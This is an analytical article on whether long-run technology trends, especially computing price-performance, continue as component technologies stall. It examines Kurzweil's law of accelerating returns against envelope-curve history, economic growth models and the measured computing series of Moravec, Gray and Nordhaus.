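# Paradigm succession: whether long-run technology trends continue when the technologies behind them stall

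## The claim that a trend outlives its technologies

Paradigm succession is the replacement of one technology by a different one that does the same job, around the time the older one stops improving. Forecasters are interested in it because some measures of technical progress have kept rising through several such replacements. Computing is the usual example. Clerks processed the 1890 United States census on electromechanical tabulators. Later machines used relays (electrically operated switches), then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits (chips). The amount of calculation a dollar could buy kept growing, although none of these devices supplied the best computers for the whole century.

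The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, concluded that new ways of building computers will keep replacing old ones as those reach their limits. Critics answer that people pick out such series already knowing how they turned out, and that other trends ended because no replacement came. The dispute is mainly about what the history of computing lets us expect the next time a technology reaches its limits.

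### Trends, S-curves and envelopes

An aggregate trend is the improvement over time in a measure of some function, whatever technology supplies that function. For computing, the measure is often price-performance, or performance per inflation-adjusted unit of money. A component technology is one particular way of supplying the function, such as vacuum tubes. Hawxhurst's *Net Technical Assessment* (1974), a report for the Pentagon's research agency, illustrates the difference with aircraft materials. Wood, steel, aluminium and composites each have their own curve of strength per unit of weight, and an overall trend in that measure runs across all of them.

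Whether a trend outlives its technologies depends on the choice of measure. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, sort technologies by broad function for this reason. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) notes that, with a suitable measure, products of quite different design and from different manufacturers often fall close to a single curve. Hawxhurst showed how a bad measure can mislead with the example of the explosive power of weapons, which climbs almost vertically on a chart from gunpowder shells to the hydrogen bomb. Physics allowed no further class of bomb that would continue that line. Hawxhurst argued that area covered per unit of bomb weight would be a better measure and would bring quite different weapons into the series.

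Component technologies tend to follow an S-curve: slow improvement, then fast, then slowing again towards a ceiling. The simplest mathematical version is the logistic equation,

dx/dt = kx(L − x),

where x is performance, L is the ceiling and k is a constant. While x is small compared with L, the bracket hardly changes and growth is close to exponential. As x approaches L the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the improvement. A lasting fall in the rate of improvement, to near zero or far below its earlier level, is a stall.

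A successor is a different component technology that overtakes the old one on the same measure. It usually starts out worse. The handover is the period when the new technology replaces the old one as the best performer. The envelope is the curve of the best performance by any technology at each date, so it can keep rising even though each technology's own curve flattens.

Charts of these trends nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth with a doubling time T follows y = y₀ · 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log y = log y₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks, curves upwards on such a chart, and growth that stalls flattens out. The logarithmic scale makes exponential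 growth easy to recognise, but it also makes departures from the trend look small. If the axis spans fifteen powers of ten, a machine twice as good as the trend line sits only 2 per cent of the chart's height above it.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" for a component technology, understood broadly as a method or approach to solving a problem. He argues that a paradigm provides exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, when a paradigm shift allows exponential growth to continue. In this scheme, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one S-curve, while the growth of computation as a whole is a continuing exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises this picture as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than those before it.

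He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. His chart of 49 machines shows the four transitions between them, all in the twentieth century.

Two feedbacks are supposed to drive the process. The first works through tools. Engineers use the products of one stage to make the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers. The second works through resources: as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. Kurzweil puts both into a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = C₂V. Together these give

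dW/dt = C₁C₂W,

so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. For the second feedback he multiplies the rate at which knowledge accumulates by total spending on computation, N, which itself grows exponentially. The growth rate of W is then C₁C₂N, and it rises exponentially too. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for this case contains a slip. It reduces to a constant raised to the power t², for which the growth rate rises only linearly, but his equations do yield the double exponential he describes.)

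The equations include no paradigms, ceilings or handovers. In them, computing power always rises in proportion to knowledge, which is the relationship a stall puts in doubt. If computing power (V) hits a ceiling and spending is held fixed, knowledge in the model grows by a constant amount each year, and exponential growth stops until something lifts the ceiling. The feedbacks can explain why improvement might accelerate within a paradigm, but they don't by themselves explain why a successor should be available when that paradigm ends.

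Kurzweil has a separate, more historical argument for this. In a talk published by the website Edge, he described how engineers made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller until they could no longer keep the vacuum. By then transistors were already used in radios and other niche products, and computing switched to them. He added that when people see the end of one paradigm coming, the pressure to research the next one increases. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that twenty or more candidates were waiting to replace Moore's law. He said that people can't always tell beforehand which will win, but that "invariably" one of them fits.

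This reasonably explains why effort shifts towards alternatives, and having many candidates does improve the odds, but the research that this pressure produces can still fail. Robert Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gave controlled nuclear fusion as an example. The hydrogen bomb followed the fission bomb so quickly that most scientists expected a fusion reactor to follow the fission reactor without much more trouble. They then ran into previously unknown instabilities in hot plasma, and by the time Ayres wrote, the expected date of a working power plant was being pushed back every year. Ayres described technical progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs that are not random, though their exact timing is very hard to predict.

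Kurzweil responds to one familiar objection, that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He replies that the resources that matter for technology are the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply, and that neither is close to running out. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but places that limit beyond the twenty-first century. His reply addresses only the ultimate limit, and a trend could still stall for decades well below it.

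### Where the idea came from

Fisher and Severini trace the idea of a law of acceleration to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to technological change in general. He later predicted that the rate of progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

The more direct ancestor is the envelope curve, a method of technological forecasting that Ayres developed and defended in the 1960s. According to Hawxhurst, Ayres called the overall trend in a capability the "macrovariable", the capability of each particular approach a "microvariable", and the replacement of one approach by another "escalation". The method was useful to planners because they could extrapolate the envelope to forecast continued growth without having to say which invention would deliver it, whereas extrapolating a single technology would forecast a plateau.

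That is also the method's weak point, and forecasters of the time knew it. In 1977 François Hetman wrote in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, that envelopes rest on an assumption of inertia, in which development keeps its pace as the latest and most efficient system displaces its predecessor, often before the predecessor has used up its possibilities. Many published envelopes were straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but Hetman expected the envelope itself to flatten into a logistic curve in the long run. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects only the components to saturate, at least for this century. Hetman also remarked that the literature had been repeating the same examples for a decade.

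In 1986 the management consultant Richard Foster brought S-curves to business readers, but he plotted performance against cumulative research effort instead of time. Ayres reproduces his figures for the cords that reinforce tyres. The first $60 million of research on rayon cord raised its performance by 800 per cent, the next $15 million added 25 per cent, and the last $25 million added 5 per cent. By then nylon was already better, though nearing its own limit, and polyester was improving fast. Foster's choice of axis matters because a technology's performance can also level off over time when its backers stop paying for research, which looks the same as a physical limit on a chart against calendar years.

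Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), he extended the growth described by Moore's law back to machines built before the chip by measuring computing power relative to cost instead of counting transistors. Kurzweil's series takes the same approach.

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" more broadly than the economist Giovanni Dosi, who introduced the term "technological paradigm" in 1982 for a shared pattern of solving selected problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials. A paradigm in Dosi's sense also shapes what engineers count as progress, so a new one may change how progress is measured. Kurzweil's claim requires the measure to stay the same, since otherwise there would be no single trend to continue. Discrete transistors and integrated circuits also rely on the same semiconductor physics, so someone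 applying Dosi's definition could well treat them as one paradigm, where Kurzweil counts two.

### Three claims of different strength

Kurzweil makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The historical claim is that some past trends continued across several component technologies. In computing, he writes, a new paradigm has taken over "at least four times". The forecast is that a given trend will get past its next stall, and he writes of computation that "we can confidently predict its continuation". The general law is that, across technology as a whole, new technologies reliably arrive to replace those that stall.

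The historical claim is the easiest to check. It would fail for a particular series if the measure changed meaning, so that early and late points were not comparable, or if the trend broke when one technology replaced another and only looked continuous on a compressed scale. It would also be much less interesting if one component technology had supplied nearly all the improvement. A series that avoids all these problems still shows only that succession can happen.

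A forecast for a particular trend needs a measure, a rate and a date, all fixed beforehand. A stall counts against the forecast if no successor technology restores the earlier rate by a definite deadline. Without a deadline, a stall could never count against the forecast, because a successor might still appear later. If performance doubles every two years, stops improving for ten years and then resumes its old pace, it stays permanently at 1/32 of the level on the original trend line. A stall can also have economic rather than physical causes. Hawxhurst noted that particle accelerators had fallen short of their envelope because the next machines cost too much.

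The general law faces the hardest test. If "invariably" is taken literally, a single technology that stalled and was never replaced, despite continuing demand for its function, would refute it. A more charitable version says that successors usually arrive. Testing that version requires choosing a large set of technologies without regard to their outcome and counting how many of those that stalled were replaced. Kurzweil says that the law "applies to all of technology", and also that it can be measured with remarkable precision in information-based technologies. If defenders respond to a failure elsewhere by saying that the law really concerns information, they have narrowed the claim, and the evidence for it has to come from information technologies alone.

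These claims do not support one another equally. A trend may have continued through four handovers and still fail at the fifth. A forecast for one trend can also be sound without any general law, if engineers already have a successor working and know roughly what it will cost. Kurzweil, however, mostly bases his confidence about computation on the general law, of which he regards computation as one example among many, so doubts about the law weaken his forecast too. In *Turning point*, an article on economic growth, Ayres (2006) recalled that he had once defended envelope forecasting with a more modest argument from inertia, that the future is more likely than not to continue past trends. By then he doubted that the economy would keep growing exponentially until 2100, partly because the efficiency with which industrial societies turn energy into useful work had improved most before 1970.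 Economic growth is a different quantity from the performance of a technology, but in both cases an argument from inertia gives a reason to expect a trend to continue and little indication of how long it will.

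## When saturating technologies add up to steady growth

Kurzweil's equations leave out the ceiling on each technology and the handover from one technology to the next. A simple algebraic model that includes both shows which quantities must hold steady for the envelope to keep growing exponentially.

### The envelope formula

The logistic equation has the solution

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−a(t − m))),

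where L is the ceiling, m is the date at which performance reaches half of it, and a (which equals kL in the earlier notation) is the growth rate at the start.

Suppose that each successor has a ceiling G times as high as its predecessor's and reaches its midpoint T years later, with the same a. Each curve is then a copy of the one before it, G times higher and T years later. The envelope E therefore repeats itself in the same way, E(t + T) = G · E(t), and its average growth rate is

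g = ln(G)/T.

If G is 100 and T is 15 years, g is 4.605/15, or 0.307 a year, and performance doubles every 2.3 years.

The formula does not contain a, but a has to be larger than g. Otherwise the successor would have been ahead of the old technology from the start, and there would be no handover. So each technology must improve faster than the long-run trend while it is young. With a at 0.6, performance doubles in about 14 months just after a handover and grows by less than 1 per cent a year just before the next one. On a logarithmic chart, the envelope is a series of rounded steps, never more than about five times the value of a straight line through the handover points.

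In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis argued against Kurzweil by pointing out that successive S-curves have periods of slow growth between them. This model has such pauses too, every fifteen years, and its long-run trend is still exponential. The pauses become a problem for the trend only if they grow longer.

### One late successor

If one successor arrives 10 years late and later ones keep to the usual intervals, performance stays near the old ceiling for an extra decade while the original trend line rises by a factor of 100^(10/15), or about 21.5. Growth returns to its old rate once the successor arrives, but performance remains permanently below the original trend line by that factor.

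The delay barely changes the long-run average. Four steps now take 70 years instead of 60 and still multiply performance by 100 million. The average growth rate falls to 0.263 a year, and the average doubling time rises from 2.3 years to 2.6.

R², the usual measure of fit, doesn't reveal much either. On a logarithmic chart, the best straight line through the points where the series reaches a new ceiling, in years 0, 15, 30, 55 and 70, accounts for 99 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.99). Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complained that Kurzweil prints R² values on his exponential fits as if they guaranteed quality, and this example supports the complaint. A century-long chart can look straight and still contain a decade in which almost nothing improved. Anyone who used the trend in year 30 to plan for year 40 would have had about a twentieth of the performance they expected.

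### Shrinking waits and bigger steps

If T shrinks or G grows, growth becomes superexponential. How fast it becomes depends heavily on how T shrinks. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the time between paradigm shifts, T, was halving every decade. If so, and if G stays fixed, the growth rate doubles each decade. This is double exponential growth, which is very fast but finite at every date.

Now suppose each wait is 80 per cent as long as the one before, starting from 15 years. The waits add up to 15/(1 − 0.8), or 75 years, so infinitely many successors would have to arrive in that time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues report statistical tests that found shrinking doubling times in six series. They note that performance cannot become infinite, so a trend on such a path has to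 break before it reaches the singularity.

With T fixed, growth accelerates if G rises from one step to the next. Computing seems closer to this case. Kurzweil dates the transistor to about 1947 and the integrated circuit to about 1958, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 after sixty years. By these dates, the integrated circuit's interval is several times longer than the transistor's, although he also reports that performance doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by about 2000. Even doubling every two years for sixty years multiplies performance by about a billion. Because that growth is a single step by one component technology, it gives little evidence about whether successors arrive on time.

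### Search among random ideas

The formula describes steady growth without explaining it. An explanation has to show why G and T, or at least the ratio ln(G)/T, should be steady. Economists have asked why productivity grows at a fairly constant rate, usually without framing the question in terms of paradigms, and their models apply here too.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw techniques at random from a pool that never changes, and producers use only the best technique found so far. After K draws, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K. Records therefore arrive at a steady pace only if K grows exponentially,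 which requires research effort to keep growing.

How much each record improves on the last depends on the pool's upper tail, or how quickly very good techniques become rare. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the working paper behind the article, Kortum (1994) proved that the Pareto distribution is the only one in which the average percentage improvement is the same however good the current technique is. In this distribution, the chance that a draw beats x is x^(−β). The best technique then improves in proportion to K^(1/β), so if K grows at the rate g_K, performance grows at g_K/β.

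In the envelope formula, the average wait T is 1/g_K and the average of ln(G) is 1/β. Hundredfold steps every 15 years would require the stock of past research to grow by 6.7 per cent a year and β to be about 0.22. Kortum assumes that β is above 1, which limits the typical step to a factor of less than 2.7. He also notes that econometric estimates generally put 1/β below 0.1, which would make a typical record an improvement of 10 per cent or less. So the model, as he calibrates it, describes ordinary patents and not the replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors.

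It also makes the waits random. If successors arrive like Kortum's records, with an average wait of 15 years, about 19 per cent of waits last 25 years or more, so the ten-year delay in the worked example would be quite normal. Kortum still gets smooth growth because he spreads research over a continuum of goods, so good and bad luck cancel out. A trend in one function, such as computation per dollar, has much less to average over. I think this is the main reason to be careful about using a theory of steady economic growth to explain a steady technology trend.

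Exponential growth can also fail in the model. If very good techniques are rarer than in a Pareto distribution, as they are with an exponential tail, the same research effort raises performance by a constant amount each year, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If research effort stops growing, K rises only linearly, and the growth rate also falls towards zero, even with a Pareto tail. In Kortum's full model, an economy without population growth ends up with no researchers and no further improvement.

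Nagy and colleagues explain the timing differently. They suppose that an innovation is complete only when the last of many separate requirements is met, and they add an assumption about how costs combine. The trend's shape then depends on the distribution of the dates when those last requirements are met. One family of distributions gives exponential growth, but it is the borderline between a family that gives slower growth and one that gives a finite-time singularity.

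### Recombining old ideas

Kortum models research as independent draws from a fixed pool. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman observes that inventors build new ideas out of old ones, and compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make nearly 500,000. If every pair yielded something useful at no cost, growth would explode. Weitzman concludes that because potential ideas are abundant, people's capacity to turn them into usable ones eventually limits growth.

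Growth in such a model depends on the resources that go into this development work. It can be exponential if the economy keeps devoting a constant share of a growing output to research. In *Towards endogenous recombinant growth*, Tsur and Zemel modeled an economy that sets its research spending optimally. They found that growth lasts only if a further condition holds and the economy starts with enough knowledge and capital; otherwise, the economy stagnates. Kurzweil's long list of candidates to replace Moore's law therefore looks less reassuring, since each needs money and time to develop.

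Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) combines the two approaches. It treats ideas as recipes that either include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. As in Kortum's model, each recipe has a random productivity and producers use the best one. Jones proves that the number of recipes tried, multiplied by the chance that one more would beat the best, settles into a stable distribution around 1. If the productivity distribution has an exponential tail, the best recipe therefore improves in proportion to the logarithm of the number tried, and so in proportion to N. Going from 10 ingredients (1,024 recipes) to 20 (about a million) roughly doubles the best result. If N grows exponentially, so does performance, even without a Pareto tail.

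The theorem covers other tails too, and exponential growth turns out to need the right match between the tail and the pace of search.

| Upper tail of the pool | Number of ideas tried grows exponentially | Number of ideas tried is 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (very good ideas fairly common) | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential |
| Lognormal | Slower than exponential | Faster than exponential |
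| Exponential | Constant yearly gains | Exponential growth |
| Normal | Shrinking yearly gains | Exponential growth, at half the rate of N |
| Gompertz (very good ideas extremely rare) | Shrinking yearly gains | Constant yearly gains |
| Any pool with a best possible idea | Approaches a ceiling | Approaches a ceiling |

Patents provide some evidence on which model is closer to the truth. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of record-breaking ideas, and he could point to about 40,000 patents granted to US inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones predicts an exponentially rising flow, because each improvement is small. But by 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them of US origin. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, so Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified by comparing the text of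 each patent with earlier and later ones. That count grew more than twentyfold over the century, though it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. The evidence leans towards Jones, though nobody has a good measure of ideas.

If Jones is right, improvements become smaller and more frequent, so G and T both fall while the ratio ln(G)/T stays constant. Such a trend could be very reliable, but the reliability would come from a growing number of small advances rather than from a new paradigm every fifteen years.

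The model relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that researchers can search a set of recipes that soon outnumbers the atoms in the universe. Jones answers that they can discard most bad combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters discard bad moves. This is plausible for obviously bad ideas, but less plausible for a new kind of switch whose faults show up only after years of work. The second is that recipes are independent even when they share ingredients. Jones leaves the alternative to later research, but every computer built from vacuum tubes shares the limits of vacuum tubes. Shared limits like these produce S-curves, so the model's explanation of steady growth depends partly on leaving out the stalls.

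### Kurzweil's feedbacks

Kurzweil's own explanation is that better computers help people build better computers. A slightly more general version of his equation is

dW/dt = cW^p,

where W is knowledge, c is a constant and p measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, shows that any p above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil doubts that outcome because matter and energy appear to be finite. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen is more willing to extrapolate: Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, describes a similar feedback between efficiency and innovation and derives a singularity around 2040 from a hyperbolic growth model.

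Neither of them discusses p below 1 at length, though this is the case to expect if discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. With p at one half, knowledge grows roughly as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Kurzweil considers his assumption of proportionality conservative because a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply each other's benefits. They do, but this makes existing innovations more valuable, and the effort needed to find the next one can still rise.

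The result changes if the right-hand side is multiplied by research spending that grows at a rate n. Knowledge then follows Kurzweil's double exponential if p equals 1, and ordinary exponential growth at the rate n/(1 − p) if p is below 1. For example, if p is one half and spending grows by 5 per cent a year, knowledge eventually grows by 10 per cent a year. In the 2021 version of his paper, Jones uses an equation of the same form for the number of ingredients. Growing spending seems to be the most robust route to a steady trend, because it works for any p below 1. But the growth rate starts to fall when spending stops growing.

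### Hard ceilings

A new technology can overcome the limits of the one it replaces, but not limits that apply to any technology doing the same job. Efficiency, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a device is already 20 per cent efficient, its successors can be at most five times as efficient, which is a little over two doublings. Lamps have a limit of this kind.

Let R be the ratio of the ultimate ceiling to present performance. The gains from all future steps, multiplied together, cannot exceed R, so at most ln(R)/ln(G) full steps remain. With G = 100, not even one full step remains if R is 5, and at most six remain if R is a trillion. Six steps take 90 years if T is 15.

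A technology's limits can depend on how its progress is measured. A solar panel's efficiency has a firm upper bound, but the power it supplies per dollar can keep rising as panels get cheaper. Price-performance therefore often has more room to improve than physical performance, though materials, labour and energy still cost something. In computing, the physical limits appear remote. Nagy and colleagues mention a bound on how fast quantum systems can change state, but also note that the cost of a chip factory might become an obstacle sooner. By one estimate they quote, that cost was doubling every three years.

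### An S-curve made of S-curves

Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that successive S-curves fit inside a larger S-curve, which must also saturate. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, in three waves. Both fit his description, but both also had an obvious finite total, since the number of stable elements is limited and so is the land in Italy where track can be laid.

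In Modis's construction, the component curves last longest in the middle of the large curve and get shorter towards both ends. He therefore takes ever quicker successions as a sign of exhaustion, while Kurzweil takes them as a sign of acceleration. If generations of a product now last 30 per cent as long as the longest-lived one did, Modis's table places the whole field at about 87 per cent of its ceiling. This assumes that the larger curve is logistic, which is the point in dispute. The size of the steps is a better guide, because as T shrinks, G falls towards 1 in an exhausted field but not in an accelerating one.

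Modis also tries to estimate how much growth remains. A logistic curve falls 15 per cent short of the matching exponential when it reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he considers the difference plain by then. A curve that hasn't visibly bent therefore has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it, though the ceiling could equally be a million times higher. To get a maximum, Modis uses the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point where an exponential starts to look explosive. From three examples he infers that the ceiling is at most 14 times the level at the knee. But he also says that an exponential has no knee and that where it seems to be depends on the observer.

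His own fits show how hard it is to find a ceiling from incomplete data. He estimated a ceiling of 9 billion people from twentieth-century population figures, but 1.75 trillion from figures for the past two thousand years, which he regarded as closer to fiction than to science. He put the ceiling for internet use at 72 per cent of Americans and 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union, with about a decade of slow growth before any second wave. By 2020 about nine in ten Americans were online, as were more than half of people elsewhere.

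According to Modis, Kurzweil again replies that the ceiling is too remote to matter in practice. In the worked example, the envelope starts out growing at 0.307 a year. If it is a logistic with a ceiling a million times above present performance, it takes 39 years to fall 15 per cent behind a pure exponential. If the ceiling is a trillion times above present performance, it takes 84 years. Until then the two curves are practically the same, so Kurzweil's reply is a good one for forecasts of the next few decades, even if Modis is right about the envelope's final shape. But raising the ceiling another thousandfold delays the slowdown by only about 22 years.

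## A century of computing: what the series show

Computing is Kurzweil's main example for all three of his claims, and several other researchers have measured its progress. Their series agree fairly well from about 1945, but they differ by a factor of hundreds for the decades before that, when two of Kurzweil's four transitions began.

### What each series counts

Kurzweil plots instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for his 49 calculators and computers. He was surprised to find that the points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Between the three-year doublings before 1950 and the yearly doublings by 2001, he finds a doubling every two years from 1950 to 1966. He also fits a formula,

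log₁₀ P = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where P is calculations per second per $1,000. It implies doubling times of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

Instructions per second is a crude measure, because one instruction can do more work on a large machine than on a small one. Moravec tried to correct for this by estimating how much information a machine delivers per second. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives his formula as

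power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8],

where the word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. The top half estimates the information in one operation. The bottom half is the average time an operation takes, assuming that machines add seven times as often as they multiply. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charted the power per dollar of 150 computers. He reported a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, then a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980. In an online excerpt from the book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year after that.

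Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999) used data from Moravec and two others. Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of owning the system for three years. He saw three separate growth curves, with this measure doubling every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985.

Nordhaus's series is the largest, with 253 devices, and starts with people calculating by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. No single test suits both that person and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. He used addition time for the earliest machines, an index that also covers memory, word length and the time to move data in and out for machines from the Second World War to about 1975, and benchmarks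 that include chess, image recognition and fluid dynamics for later ones.

A chained index can drift, because small errors at each join may build up. To test for this, a colleague of Nordhaus had a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is close after so many joins, but the test covered only arithmetic. Two office benchmarks agreed less well with each other. On the same 30 machines over eleven months, one showed performance per dollar improving by 38 per cent a year and the other by 24 per cent. Over ten years that gap would amount to a factor of four, which is small compared with the seven-trillion-fold fall in the cost of a calculation that Nordhaus finds between 1850 and 2006.

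| Series | Machines | Doubling time before electronic computers | Doubling time in the mid-century decades | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 49 | 3 years (1910–1950) | 2 years (1950–1966) | 1 year |
| Moravec | 150 | About 4 years (1900–1940) | 2 years (1950s–1970s) | 1 year |
| Gray | Mostly other people's data | 7 years (1890–1960) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) | 1 year |
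| Nordhaus | 253 | More than 20 years (before 1945) | 1.5 to 3.2 years (1945–1985) | About 1 year |

The agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gray took data from Moravec and Nordhaus used some of Moravec's estimates. The disagreement about the early machines is more informative, because it arose despite the shared data.

### The break in the 1940s

Nordhaus quotes logarithmic growth rates, for which the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. Comparing the typical machine of each period with that of the next, he finds that the cost of computing power fell by 1.1 per cent a year from the late nineteenth century to 1900–1939, and by 5.3 per cent a year from then to the 1940s. Between the 1940s and the 1950s the rate jumped to 38.9 per cent. (His printed cost for the 1950s, about $76 per million units, doesn't fit these rates and looks like a misprint for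 76 cents.)

Nordhaus puts the overall gains before the 1940s at around 3 per cent a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. In a separate regression on 235 machines, he finds that costs fell even more slowly before 1945, by 0.6 per cent a year. The standard error is 1.0, so the data are compatible with no decline. His best estimate for the date of the break is 1944, though he can't statistically distinguish it from the years around it.

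The early data are poor. Nordhaus and a research assistant collected figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three, and he warns that everything before 1945 is "subject to large errors".

Even errors of that size can't reconcile his figures with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies performance per dollar by about 10,000. Gray's seven-year doubling gives a factor of about 50 over the same forty years. Nordhaus's figures imply a factor of about 40, assuming growth of 3 per cent a year until 1944 and 45 per cent a year after that. Mistakes by a factor of three at both ends of the period would account for a ninefold discrepancy, but the actual discrepancy is more than two hundredfold.

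Part of the reason seems to be that Kurzweil's curve starts too low. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk could total a column of figures six times as fast with one of its adding machines as by hand. That is about 6 units of computing power on Nordhaus's scale, where one instruction per second on a later computer is worth about 150, so the adding machine was equivalent to about 0.04 instructions per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 0.00005 calculations per second per $1,000 for 1909, so a machine this fast would lie on his curve only if it cost about $800,000 in late-1990s money. That is roughly a century's wages for the eight-dollar-a-week clerk in the company's example.

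Nordhaus counts about 120,000 calculating devices manufactured between 1901 and 1910, and manufacturers could hardly have sold so many at anything near that price. The conversion is rough, and adding the operator's wages to the cost would close some of the gap, but not most of it. A curve that starts well below the best machines of its day will exaggerate later growth.

Other evidence suggests that progress before the war was slow. Nordhaus describes five contests held in Tokyo in 1946 between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion won four of them. Adding 50 numbers of three to six digits took him 75 seconds on average and the calculator operator 120. An ordinary abacus user was much slower, perhaps only 10 per cent faster than someone with pencil and paper. Still, electric calculators can't have been very far ahead of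 manual methods if an abacus champion could beat one. According to Nordhaus, the best machines before the war were between ten and a hundred times as fast as manual calculation, compared with Moravec's figure of a thousand.

The next table gives the rates from Nordhaus's regression, with the technologies that supplied the machines in his sample.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing power (logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve | Technologies in the sample |
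|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century | Manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relay, first tubes |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | Mainly vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | Transistors, first microprocessors |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | Last transistor machines, microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | Microprocessors |
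| After 1995 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | Microprocessors |

Changes in the pace of growth match changes in technology poorly, although Nordhaus doesn't treat the integrated circuits that came before the microprocessor (a central processor on a single chip) as a separate stage. Growth took off when tubes arrived, but didn't detectably change when transistors replaced them. The second acceleration, around 1985, came more than a decade after the first microprocessor and about 25 years after the first integrated circuit. In Kurzweil's account, it fell in the middle of a paradigm.

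This is good evidence for the historical claim in one case, the move from tubes to transistors between 1945 and 1965, when computing's growth rate barely changed. The earlier move from electromechanical machines and relays to tubes does not support the claim, because the growth rate became many times higher. Extrapolating the very slow trend before tubes in 1940 would not have predicted the computers of 1950.

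### Smooth acceleration or a single jump

Kurzweil would answer that growth was accelerating all along, and that double exponential growth starts slowly. Nagy and colleagues tested this idea on data that Koh and Magee had collected on storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. Each of these three functions has one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar, which makes six series, and five of them begin in the nineteenth century. The calculation series run from mechanical calculators through tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, the storage series from punched cards to optical discs, and the transmission series from single cables to optical fibre.

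Koh and Magee kept a data point only if it beat every earlier one, a rule with a bias of its own. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance, assuming a constant growth rate and errors that are independent of each other. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible family of curves,

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

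and allowed errors close together in time to be correlated. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into ordinary exponential growth. If λ is negative, the doubling time gets shorter by the same amount every year, which leads to a finite-time singularity. In all six series λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount. Nagy and colleagues attached no importance to the dates of the singularities, since the uncertainties were far too large.

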